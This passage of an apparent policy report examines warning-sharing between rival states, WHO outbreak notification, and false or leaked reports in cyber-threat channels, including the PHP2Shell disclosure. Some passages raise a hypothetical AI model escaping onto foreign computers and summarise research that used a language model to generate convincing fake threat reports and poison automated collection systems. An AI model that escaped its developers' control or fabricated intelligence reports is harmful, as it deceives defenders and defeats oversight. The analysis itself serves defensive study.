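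The CIA told Banco and Landay that it participates fully in these assessments, and the director's office said it was producing them at close to the usual rate. A new director took over in August 2026 and has resumed some briefings to Congress. Still, a quarrel over authority interrupted the work of the director's office and the center, both of which exist because of what went wrong in 2001.

### Warnings between adversaries

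Governments that are hostile to each other can still share an enemy. The United States maintains intelligence contacts with some adversaries on specific issues of mutual concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships*. Dover notes in *Trust in Interstate Intelligence Sharing* that intelligence agencies can deal with rivals more freely than diplomats can. A 2015 American directive requires agencies that learn of a specific plan to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people to warn the intended victims, including foreigners. Agencies can withhold the warning if it would endanger a source.

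| Warning | What the sender passed on | What the receiver did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia to the US, March 2011 | Tamerlan Tsarnaev was an extremist who planned to join militants in Russia | The FBI investigated and closed the case | Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people |
| US to Russia, December 2017 | Details of an Islamic State plot in St Petersburg | Russia arrested the suspects | No attack; President Putin thanked President Trump |
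| US to Iran, before January 3, 2024 | Islamic State planned an attack in Iran | Unclear | Two bombs in Kerman killed more than 90 people |
| US to Russia, March 2024 | Extremists planned to attack large gatherings in Moscow | Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings | Gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall |

After the Russian warning about Tsarnaev, the FBI checked its databases and interviewed him and his parents. It found no link to terrorism and closed the case in June 2011. It asked Russia for more details but got no useful reply. American inspectors general reviewed the case after the bombing and found that Russia had withheld an intercepted call in which Tsarnaev and his mother discussed jihad, the New York Times reported in 2014. Protecting its sources may have mattered more to Moscow than helping the FBI. The warning also contained wrong birth dates, and it described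 a danger to Russia. Tsarnaev did travel to Russia for six months in 2012, but the FBI did not reopen the case when he came back. A fuller warning might have led the FBI to keep watching him, though the attack came two years after the warning.

Relations between Washington and Moscow were already bad in 2017, but the Kremlin said that the CIA's information had been enough to find and arrest the plotters. Russian officers could check the warning themselves by watching the suspects and searching their homes. Acting on it also took little effort, and the arrests gave Putin a success to announce.

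In March 2024, the United States warned Russia of a possible attack while arming Ukraine against it. On March 7, the American embassy publicly told Americans to avoid large gatherings in Moscow, including concerts, for the next 48 hours. American officials also warned Russia privately, and the Washington Post later reported that they had named Crocus City Hall as a possible target. On March 19, Putin described Western statements about possible attacks as blackmail meant to frighten Russians. Three days later, gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall. Russian officials have since said the American information was too general to be useful.

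Distrust can weaken even an accurate warning. Suppose Russian officials think there is a 2 percent chance in any month that someone is planning to attack a Moscow concert. A friendly service would warn them of 90 percent of real plots and raise a false alarm in 1 percent of the months without one. A warning from that service would raise their estimate of the chance of a plot to about 65 percent. If they think instead that the sender would invent a warning in 20 percent of the months without a plot, a warning would raise their estimate to only about 8 percent.

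But 8 percent is still four times the original risk, and it would easily justify more armed guards at the largest concert halls. So distrust isn't a good excuse for ignoring a warning when precautions are cheap. Putin may have seen a greater downside to them, because visibly following American advice during a war is politically damaging. The 48-hour limit may also have done some harm, since anyone who relaxed when it passed would have been unprepared on March 22.

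Much less is known about the warning to Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that the warning was specific about the location and arrived early enough to be useful, but this account comes from American officials. Iran may have doubted it, or may have tried and failed to protect a very large crowd. We can't tell from these cases how often such warnings work, because governments seldom publicise the attacks they prevent, and the press looks hard for missed warnings after a massacre.

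In all four cases, a common enemy was enough for some information to be shared, probably because the senders lost little by giving these warnings. The information was most useful in 2017, when the receiver could test it independently and act on it without embarrassment. An American company whose AI model had escaped onto computers in China could make its warning easier to believe by including fingerprints of the model's files, so that Chinese engineers could search for the files. But anyone who found them would have a copy of the company's most valuable product, which might be enough to keep the company from giving a warning.

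## Outbreak notification under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every state to share information about outbreaks, but warnings still arrive late, partly because the first country to report an outbreak can lose much of its tourism and trade. Sharing should be easier for health ministries than for intelligence services, because a ministry that reports an outbreak has no informant to protect and a virus doesn't change in response to a published warning.

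### From a sick patient to a global alert

Suppose a district hospital admits nine people with severe pneumonia, and two of the nurses who treat them fall ill. The hospital tells the district health office, which tells the ministry. The ministry has 48 hours to assess an urgent report like this one, using a test in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
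- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). It must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, whatever the answers. The fourth question treats the risk of travel or trade restrictions as a reason to report, even though that risk discourages most governments from reporting.

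Article 6, as published by the Council of the European Union, requires the ministry to notify WHO "within 24 hours of assessment." Because the deadline runs from the assessment rather than the first patient, a ministry that hasn't heard about the nine patients isn't late, and one that wants to wait can say it is still assessing.

WHO also follows news reports, rumours and services such as ProMED, where doctors and other observers have posted accounts of outbreaks since the 1990s, so it doesn't have to rely on governments. When it finds a worrying report, it asks the country's government to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the government won't cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO may tell other states what it knows. It can't send investigators without the government's permission.

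WHO normally does not share an official notification with other states until the disease has spread abroad, control has failed or the event has become an emergency. This protects the reporting country but further delays the warning to everyone else.

WHO's director-general can declare a *public health emergency of international concern* after consulting a committee of outside experts. WHO then recommends measures, but states don't have to follow them. A state may go further and close its border if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would work. It must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. The Regulations contain no penalty for a state that closes its border without good grounds or hides an outbreak.

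### Who pays for the warning

Suppose a country that depends on tourism finds a strange cluster of pneumonia with a 10 percent chance of being the start of an epidemic. If the government reports it now, travel bans and cancelled holidays will cost the country $1 billion. If the government waits two weeks, there is a 90 percent chance that the cluster dies out without anyone abroad hearing of it, and a 10 percent chance that the epidemic grows and costs the country $3 billion. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $300 million, which is $700 million less than the cost of reporting. But if the delay would make an epidemic $50 billion more expensive for the rest of the world, waiting costs other countries $5 billion on average.

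In the earlier example with ten firms, the cost of sending a warning came from legal advice, staff time and lost business. When a country reports an outbreak, the countries that receive the warning impose most of the cost. They could agree in advance not to close their borders, but once a warning arrives, each government has a reason to protect its own voters by breaking that promise.

Unofficial reports make silence less attractive to a government. In this example, if WHO has an 80 percent chance of finding out within days anyway, waiting costs an average of $860 million, still slightly less than reporting. If getting caught costs another $250 million in lost trust, the average rises to $1.06 billion, and reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

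These figures are invented, but governments do seem to respond to such incentives. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (2014), Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani studied meningitis reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After a 1987 outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and countries reported less. After 1996, countries that reported an outbreak could get vaccines through a new international scheme, and some that hadn't reported before began to do so. Other things also changed over those 36 years, so the study can't rule out different explanations, but reporting moved in the expected direction both times.

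Local officials face the same pressures, and a national government can't report an outbreak they hide from it. In *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a 2026 study, an epidemiologist describes investigating cholera in a municipality that didn't want to declare an outbreak because it was a tourist destination. The 56 epidemiologists who answered the study's survey rated fear of economic damage about as high a barrier as difficulty coordinating with other agencies.

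### SARS and the new rules

Before 2005, the Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) when it appeared in Guangdong province. On February 10, 2003, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a strange disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people there. The next day, the Chinese health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths. It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun on November 16, 2002, 87 days before that report, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

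The ministry soon told WHO that the outbreak was coming under control. Later that month, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to other travellers. SARS reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion. Because China's report was late and reassuring, hospitals elsewhere had little idea what to look for.

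Secrecy did not spare China economic losses. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* reports that the country's hotels lost 80 percent of their guests during the outbreak. It is hard to say how much of this was a penalty for reporting, since many travellers would have avoided a dangerous new disease however they had learned of it. But a government that looks only at the weeks after an announcement may well conclude that announcing an outbreak causes large economic losses.

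Attempts to revise the Regulations began before 2003, but SARS made them more urgent, according to *Prospects for Emerging Infections in East and Southeast Asia*. The version states adopted in 2005 covers any dangerous event, including a new disease, and formally allows WHO to act on unofficial reports. It also requires every state to build the capacity to detect outbreaks.

### Ebola in West Africa

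The West African Ebola epidemic probably began in December 2013, when a small boy died in a village in Guinea. Guinea reported Ebola to WHO in March 2014, soon after a laboratory had identified the virus. Most of the three-month delay came before anyone in the government knew what was happening. Think Global Health's *Pandemic Prevention Begins at Home* cites West Africa as a place where weak surveillance delayed detection, a problem that a promise to report outbreaks can't fix.

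WHO then waited until August 8, more than four months after Guinea's report, to declare an emergency. By then, nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that senior WHO officials had worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries and harm their economies. WHO received outbreak warnings from all countries, but it had come to share their fears about the consequences of issuing one.

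They were right to expect restrictions. WHO advised against general travel bans, but dozens of countries went beyond its advice, and Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the worst-affected countries. Tourism fell across Africa, even in countries thousands of miles from the nearest case. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

### COVID-19, December 2019 to January 2020

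| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early to mid-December | The first known patients fall ill in Wuhan |
| December 27 | A Wuhan hospital reports unusual pneumonia cases to the district disease control center |
| December 30 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices, which leak; ProMED asks its readers for information |
| December 31 | The commission publishes a bulletin describing 27 cases; WHO's office in China finds it online |
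| January 1 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| January 3 | China tells WHO of 44 cases; Wuhan police reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues |
| January 11–12 | A team in Shanghai publishes the virus's genome; China sends the sequence to WHO |
| January 13 | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| January 20 | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
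| January 22–23 | WHO's emergency committee splits, and WHO declares no emergency; Wuhan locks down |
| January 30 | WHO declares an emergency |

The Chinese government's own account, published in June 2020, says that China acted openly and responsibly, informed the public on December 31 and began regularly updating WHO and other countries on January 3. By these dates, the news took about a week to get from one hospital to the world, much less than in 2003. But WHO's revised chronology says that its staff found the Wuhan bulletin themselves, and China took two days to answer a request with a one-day deadline. Several Chinese laboratories had also sequenced the virus by early January, about a week before the genome became public.

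The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an inquiry set up by WHO at its members' request, reported in May 2021. It found that doctors in Wuhan had spotted the unusual cases quickly, but that the formal procedures for notification and declaring an emergency were much too slow. It thought WHO could have declared an emergency at the committee's first meeting on January 22, 2020. Earlier in 2021, the panel had written that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020.

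The panel most harshly criticized what other governments did next. It called February 2020 a lost month because most of them waited to see what would happen instead of preparing. By then they knew that the virus was spreading between people and that China had closed off a city of 11 million, so China's silence can't explain this part of the delay. Of the four steps from noticing to joint action, the defenders stalled at the third in early January and at the fourth in February.

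The value of an early warning depends on whether the disease can still be stopped when the warning arrives. In a 2020 modelling study in *Nature*, Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66 percent fewer Covid-19 cases by the end of February if it had begun control measures a week earlier, and 95 percent fewer if it had begun them three weeks earlier. For the 2009 influenza pandemic, however, *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* found that faster testing in California might have advanced the global alert by about a week, which would probably still have been too late to contain the virus.

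*The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (Worsnop, 2022) found that more states restricted their borders after WHO declared the emergency, even though WHO advised against travel restrictions. Some would have done so anyway as cases spread. Still, a government deciding whether to report the next outbreak has reason to expect that a declaration will bring border closures.

### South Africa reports Omicron

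South African scientists found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus in samples from November 2021 and reported it to WHO on November 24, about two weeks after the date of the earliest sample they had identified. The next day, Britain announced flight bans for six southern African countries. WHO named the variant Omicron on November 26, and the United States soon barred most travellers from eight countries in the region, several of which had reported no Omicron cases.

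The South African government complained that the travel bans punished it for being good at genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on November 19 and 23, so the variant was already in Europe before South Africa reported it. The Netherlands didn't face the same bans. The bans also disrupted the flights that brought South African laboratories the chemicals they needed to keep tracking the variant.

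Closing a border may give a government a few days to prepare hospitals, which can be worthwhile for a serious threat. But banning travel from the first country to report a variant is a poor way to gain that time if the virus is already elsewhere, because that country may only have been looking harder than others.

South Africa reported Omicron although it could have expected such a reaction. It had independent scientists with a reputation to protect, and another country would probably have found the variant within days. A government without such scientists or the prospect of quick discovery elsewhere might have waited. There is no good way to count the reports that the world's treatment of South Africa has deterred such governments from making.

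### How long outbreaks go unreported

Several studies have tried to measure these delays. Chan, Brewer and colleagues (2010), in *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection*, reviewed every outbreak report WHO published between 1996 and 2009. They identified 398 outbreaks, and according to NEJM Clinician, the start date could be determined for 281 of them. The median time from an outbreak's start to its discovery was 23 days, and the median time from its start to the first public report was 32 days.

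Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, added another five years, for a total of 347 outbreaks. The median time to discovery fell to 20 days, but the time to a public report was still 32 days. Regions differed a lot:

| Region | Median days from start to discovery | Median days from start to public report |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 27 | 43 |
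| Eastern Mediterranean | 26 | 39 |
| Europe | 20 | 31 |
| Americas | 18 | 23 |
| South-East Asia | 13 | 15 |
| Western Pacific | 5 | 19 |

The Western Pacific, which includes China, discovered outbreaks fastest but then took about two weeks to make them public, while South-East Asia took about two days. These figures are differences between medians, so they are only rough, and South-East Asia had just 25 outbreaks. But they suggest that countries that find outbreaks quickly aren't always quick to announce them.

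The 2005 Regulations took effect in June 2007. Kluberg and colleagues found that countries discovered outbreaks significantly faster after that date, but that the time to a public report did not change significantly. The new rules may explain little of the faster discovery, since the same comparison gives a stronger result when the data are split at 2005 instead of 2007. SARS and the spread of the internet are plausible alternative causes. Other research they cite links shorter delays to a free press and wider internet use.

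These figures don't measure how often countries meet the 24-hour deadline, because a "public report" could come from a newspaper or ProMED as well as a government. The studies also include only outbreaks that WHO eventually published. They leave out any that a government hid until they died out, so the true delays may be longer.

Governments may report outbreaks late because they don't know about them or because they don't want to disclose them. *Concealing Disease*, a 2019 paper by Catherine Worsnop, tried to separate the two causes with data on outbreaks from 1996 to 2014. It found evidence that unwillingness, as well as inability, delays reports, and concluded that better surveillance alone may not be enough. The two causes are hard to separate because a government that expects punishment for what it finds has less reason to pay for laboratories, and years later its reluctance will look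 like a lack of capacity.

More recent figures from Africa show faster detection but slower notification. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) examined 296 outbreaks. The median time from the first case until the national authorities heard of it fell from 14 days in 2017 to four in 2019, while the median time those authorities took to notify WHO rose from one day to four. The study could calculate the time to detection for only 184 of the outbreaks, because many had no recorded dates. If the best-run health systems also keep the best records, the real delays were longer.

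*Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) studied 83 African outbreaks in 2024 and found a median of four days to detection and less than one day to notification of national authorities, not WHO. Governments supplied the dates. Some dangerous diseases took much longer to detect. The study's one outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, went undetected for 18 days.

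### Ebola in 2026

On May 5, 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown, often fatal illness in Ituri, an eastern province of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Four health workers there had died within four days. WHO (2026) reports that a response team investigated on May 13, but the first 20 samples tested negative on the standard Ebola test. A laboratory in the capital, Kinshasa, then identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola with no approved vaccine. Congo declared an outbreak on May 15. Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day, and WHO declared an emergency on May 16.

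WHO's director-general declared this emergency before the committee met, which no director-general had done before, according to Health Policy Watch's *Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat*. At the time, WHO was still following up with both governments on their official notifications. The declaration came 11 days after the first alert, compared with 30 days after the Wuhan bulletin and more than four months after Guinea's report in 2014.

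The later speed didn't make up for the initial delay. WHO described a "critical four-week detection gap," although its dates for the first known symptoms and the laboratory result are only about three weeks apart. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) reports that within days WHO had concluded that the outbreak had probably started two months earlier. Doctors had mistaken the disease for more common fevers, and fighting in Ituri kept investigators and samples from moving. Nothing in WHO's account suggests that either government tried to hide the outbreak.

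WHO again asked every country to keep its borders open, arguing that closures push travellers to unmonitored crossings and slow the delivery of supplies. By mid-November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in eight Congolese provinces. The lack of a vaccine and the fighting contributed to that toll, so the late start doesn't explain all of it.

### New rules and a missing annex

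States amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect on September 19, 2025. The amendments create a higher level of alert, the *pandemic emergency*, as well as a committee to help states carry out the rules and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for surveillance. They keep the 24-hour deadline. They don't compensate a country for the bans that follow its report or penalise countries that impose bans without good grounds.

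The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty, and its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026. It can still learn about outbreaks from public sources and individual governments, but it needs separate agreements to replace some of what it used to get in one place from WHO. Other countries can no longer count on receiving American experts and money through WHO.

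A separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, could give countries a reason to share. WHO's member states adopted it at the World Health Assembly on May 20, 2025, according to WHO. Under its planned system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines, tests and drugs they made, at least half of it as a donation.

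In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO, objecting that companies in rich countries would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Withholding the samples made it harder for other countries to track the virus, but it also gave Indonesia leverage, and in 2011 WHO's members agreed on a sharing system for influenza.

States haven't finished the annex that sets out the details of the new system, and the agreement can't open for signature without it. They missed their deadline of May 2026 and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). In September, negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases should take part, and which pathogens should count, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS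 negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a change in the leadership of the talks in November.

Even a finished annex would solve only part of the problem. A country that shares a virus might get vaccines if a pandemic follows, but most outbreaks never become pandemics. The government in the earlier example would still lose $1 billion if it reported a cluster that died out. An insurance fund that paid for lost trade after any prompt report, including a false alarm, would compensate for that loss more directly. But it would have to guard against governments that exaggerated small outbreaks or blamed a report for an ordinary bad tourist season.

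### An opponent without a plan

A virus can't plan its spread to exploit fighting that keeps investigators out, as in Ituri, or the timing of the committee's meetings in Geneva. The delays in these outbreaks therefore came from the defenders and the difficulty of recognising a new disease. This makes outbreaks unusually clear evidence of the problems separate states have in warning one another, but they can't show how much more damage an adversary would do by exploiting those problems.

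An adversary that could plan might start in the countries with the weakest laboratories or those most afraid of losing tourists. It might also start in several countries at once, so that each government saw only a small cluster and had a good excuse to delay reporting it.

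## False reports and leaks in shared warning channels

A human or AI adversary, unlike the viruses WHO tracks, may be able to read the channels that defenders use to warn one another and send false reports through them. False reports can send defenders after an attack that isn't happening or teach them to ignore the next warning. An adversary that can read the channel learns which weaknesses the defenders have found and how long it has before they fix them.

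### Two false alarms without a liar

Warnings can be false even when everyone involved is honest. In November 2011, a state intelligence center in Illinois reported that hackers had broken into the controls of a rural water district and burned out a pump. The main evidence was a login from Russia in the system's records. The report reached the press, which treated the incident as possibly the first destructive foreign cyberattack on an American utility.

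The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security then found no sign of an intrusion. The login belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system and had checked it remotely while on holiday in Russia that June, five months before the pump failed. His username was in the records next to the Russian address. He told *Wired* that nobody had called him before the center sent out its report.

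The second false alarm began on December 29, 2016, when the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a list of internet addresses and file fingerprints that they linked to Russian hackers. Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont, checked its computers, found that one laptop had contacted an address on the list, and told the government. The next day the *Washington Post* reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the American electricity grid. The laptop wasn't connected to the grid, and the alert had gone off when an employee checked a Yahoo email account. The *Post* corrected its story.

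Burlington Electric had done what the government asks of firms. But the list included an address that innocent people also used, and officials talked to a newspaper before anyone had worked out what a match with that address meant. Other utilities may have concluded that a company that reports promptly can end up on the front page for an attack that never happened.

### What a second report is worth

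Suppose one firm in 1,000 has an intruder. A security company checks 100,000 firms, catches 90 percent of the intruders and wrongly flags 1 percent of the firms that have none. It flags 90 of the 100 firms with an intruder and 999 of the other 99,900. So a flagged firm has only about an 8 percent chance (90 in 1,089) of having an intruder.

A second, equally accurate company then checks the flagged firms independently. It flags 81 of the 90 that have intruders and about ten of the 999 that don't. If both companies flag a firm, the chance of an intruder is 81 in 91, or about 89 percent. But if the second company only repeats what the first one said, it flags all 1,089 firms and the chance stays at 8 percent.

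Even occasional copying makes a second report much less useful. If the second company does its own check nine times out of ten and repeats the first company's answer the tenth time, the chance that a warning is true when both companies report it is only about 43 percent. The second report is useful mostly because it can rule out the first company's mistakes, and occasional copying repeats many of them instead.

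Recipients often can't tell whether reports are independent. A government alert may be based on an ISAC's report, which may be based on one company's blog post, and a firm that receives all three may think that three organizations have seen the attack. An adversary can therefore mislead defenders by fooling the one source that the others repeat, or by leaving false evidence where all the sources will find it.

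### Planted evidence and machine-written reports

The makers of *Olympic Destroyer* left such evidence. In February 2018, this malicious program disrupted Wi-Fi, ticketing and the official website during the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts found resemblances to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The link to Lazarus, a North Korean group, looked almost conclusive because a hidden record of the tools used to build the program exactly matched the one in a Lazarus file.

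About a month after the attack, the security company Kaspersky showed that this record didn't match the rest of the program, which had been built with newer tools. The makers had copied the record from Lazarus to shift the blame. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Ten analysts who had all relied on the forged record would have provided no more evidence than one. Their indicators could still have been useful, because a company can block a malicious file without knowing who made it.

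An adversary can also write false reports. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Priyanka Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on real threat reports, then gave it opening sentences from such reports to continue. Ten security professionals then judged a set of texts, half of them genuine. They accepted about 79 percent of the fakes as true, and were about as likely to believe a fake as a real report. The researchers also added fakes to a database that security software uses to answer questions, and queries began returning wrong answers.

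Ten people is a small sample, and they judged the texts without investigating them. At work they might have looked for the file or address a report described. But GPT-2 was much weaker than today's models, so spotting fakes by their style has probably become harder.

Automated collection removes even that check. In *False Alarms, Real Damage* (2025), Samaneh Shafee, Alysson Bessani and Pedro Ferreira studied systems that gather threat information from social networks, forums and blogs. They generated text that misled the systems' relevance filters. If enough false text gets through, it can overwhelm the analysts, or corrupt the system's later decisions if the system learns from what it collects. The faster defenders act on shared information without reading it, the more an adversary gains from a false entry. For example, a false entry that led a bank to block its own payment supplier could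 harm the bank more than an intruder would.

### Too many reports to check

False reports can waste defenders' time even if nobody believes them. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay for reports of real security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that the share of reports that were genuine had fallen from more than 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025. Many of the rest were AI-written descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. The maintainers first asked reporters to disclose their use of AI and threatened to ban anyone who sent nonsense. They stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

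Ending the rewards removed the main reason to send junk reports, but also one reason for a skilled researcher to spend a week on curl's code. The maintainers were open to good reports made with AI. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent them a long list of problems he had found using AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes.

The maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, have a similar problem. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, counts 15 published flaws between July 1 and mid-October, against 106 reports that the team closed as harmless, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. If each published flaw came from one report, about one in eight of these reports led to a published flaw. Ruling out a false report takes as long as confirming a real one, so the team may have spent most of its checking time on reports that led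 to no published flaw. The team uses an OpenAI model to group and test reports, but a person makes every decision.

Most senders of these reports seem to have wanted money or credit. An adversary could send the same kind of report to hide a real one, and writing a hundred false reports would take far less effort than the maintainers would need to check them.

### PHP2Shell: two years of signs, ten weeks of secrecy

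In October 2026 the PHP team had to warn millions of website operators about two flaws, together called *PHP2Shell*, without telling attackers first. In the more serious one, a request that used up PHP's memory allowance at a particular moment could leave behind half-finished data that PHP would later treat as valid. This could let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. Nobody knew how to turn the flaw into an attack. Every proposed fix had serious drawbacks, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure, and the team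 is now moving to majority decisions. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, an engineer who worked on the audit writes that the audit reported two problems in the same code but filed one as only a crash.

AI-assisted work on PHP made the danger clear. The security firm Calif began its own audit on July 30, 2026, through an OpenAI program that helps open-source projects, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on August 24. According to Pearlman (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said that it needed no special tools and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

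These reports were nearly independent, like those in the calculation above, and they ended any doubt that the flaw was real. They also showed that the flaw might not stay secret, since if three groups could find it within two weeks, attackers with similar models might too.

The fix took about ten weeks, changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. Finishing it did not protect most users, because they don't directly use the source code that the PHP project publishes. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that they get PHP through distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, each of which has to prepare its own version. The team therefore gave distributors the fix early under an *embargo*, an agreement to keep it secret until a set time. It also worked with companies such as Cloudflare, whose firewalls could block attacks on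 sites that were slow to update. Close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo.

### How the secret got out

On Friday, October 16, one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says the company found the flaw on its own that night using a leading AI model and a basic prompt. It received the full details the next day.

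Someone else may have known about the flaws by then. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the fix came out, which would be October 17. The attempt could have come from a criminal, a spy or a researcher running a test.

At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' catalog numbers began to circulate online. A post on a programmers' forum said both had the maximum severity score of 10 and that the details would come out on October 22. Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, points out that the PHP team gave a score of 9.2 and a release date of October 21. But the Foundation had brought the release forward by a day because of the leak, so the post's date was probably correct when it appeared. Readers who compared the post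 with the official notice might have dismissed a real leak as a rumour.

Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread, and the Foundation says they sped up other people's attempts to build an attack (Greig 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). False information spread as well. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes, told Barnes that several of the supposed attacks shown on social media worked only against a specially modified copy of PHP.

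At 07:41 UTC on October 21, Chainguard published software containing the fix, more than six hours before the official release. An attacker could compare it with the old version to see what had changed, while most PHP users still had no fix to install.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports three reasons Lorenc gives for acting before the embargo ended: the flaw had been easy to find, much about it was already public, and several security companies in the group had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, says the companies had seen only probing and attempted break-ins. The two men also disagree about whether Chainguard told the others. Barnes thinks the decision was wrong because someone is always probing, and no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it.

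The evidence favours Barnes, since the PHP team found no working attack in circulation before the release. Lorenc couldn't have been sure of that on Tuesday night, and if criminals did have a working attack, six hours would have mattered. But he could have asked the PHP team whether it agreed that the reports showed successful attacks. Secrecy is a weakest-link problem, so one member's misreading of an ambiguous report was enough to end the embargo for everyone. Pearlman notes that attackers didn't have to do anything to cause these leaks.

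### What the attackers did

Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many sites had gone offline before the fix came out, and according to Greig, hundreds were taken down on October 21. Other sites stayed up while their operators tried to find out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and whether it had installed. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the project no longer fixes. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

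Mass exploitation attempts began shortly after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Few are known to have succeeded. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations by October 29. Another firm, Dream, described a more serious case, in which a suspected Chinese group combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the group had AI assistance. Attackers also took password data from a European government body and showed signs of using AI agents, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026).

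Whittaker (2026) wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the feared wave of website takeovers was "largely averted". But in November the PHP project fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

Because there were few known victims, some people asked whether the warnings had been exaggerated. Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reports that the security community came under scrutiny because the threats it had warned of were slow to appear. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether the community had overreacted. A successful warning can look just like a false alarm. The patches, firewall rules and shutdowns may have stopped the attacks, or the flaws may have been harder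 to exploit than people feared.

One way to test whether the precautions helped would be to check how often attackers broke into servers that stayed online without a patch or a firewall rule. If they rarely did, the precautions deserve less credit. The known break-ins give only a rough idea, since spies try to avoid being noticed. Either way, operators who took their sites down and then heard of six successful attacks may respond more slowly next time.

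### How many defenders to tell

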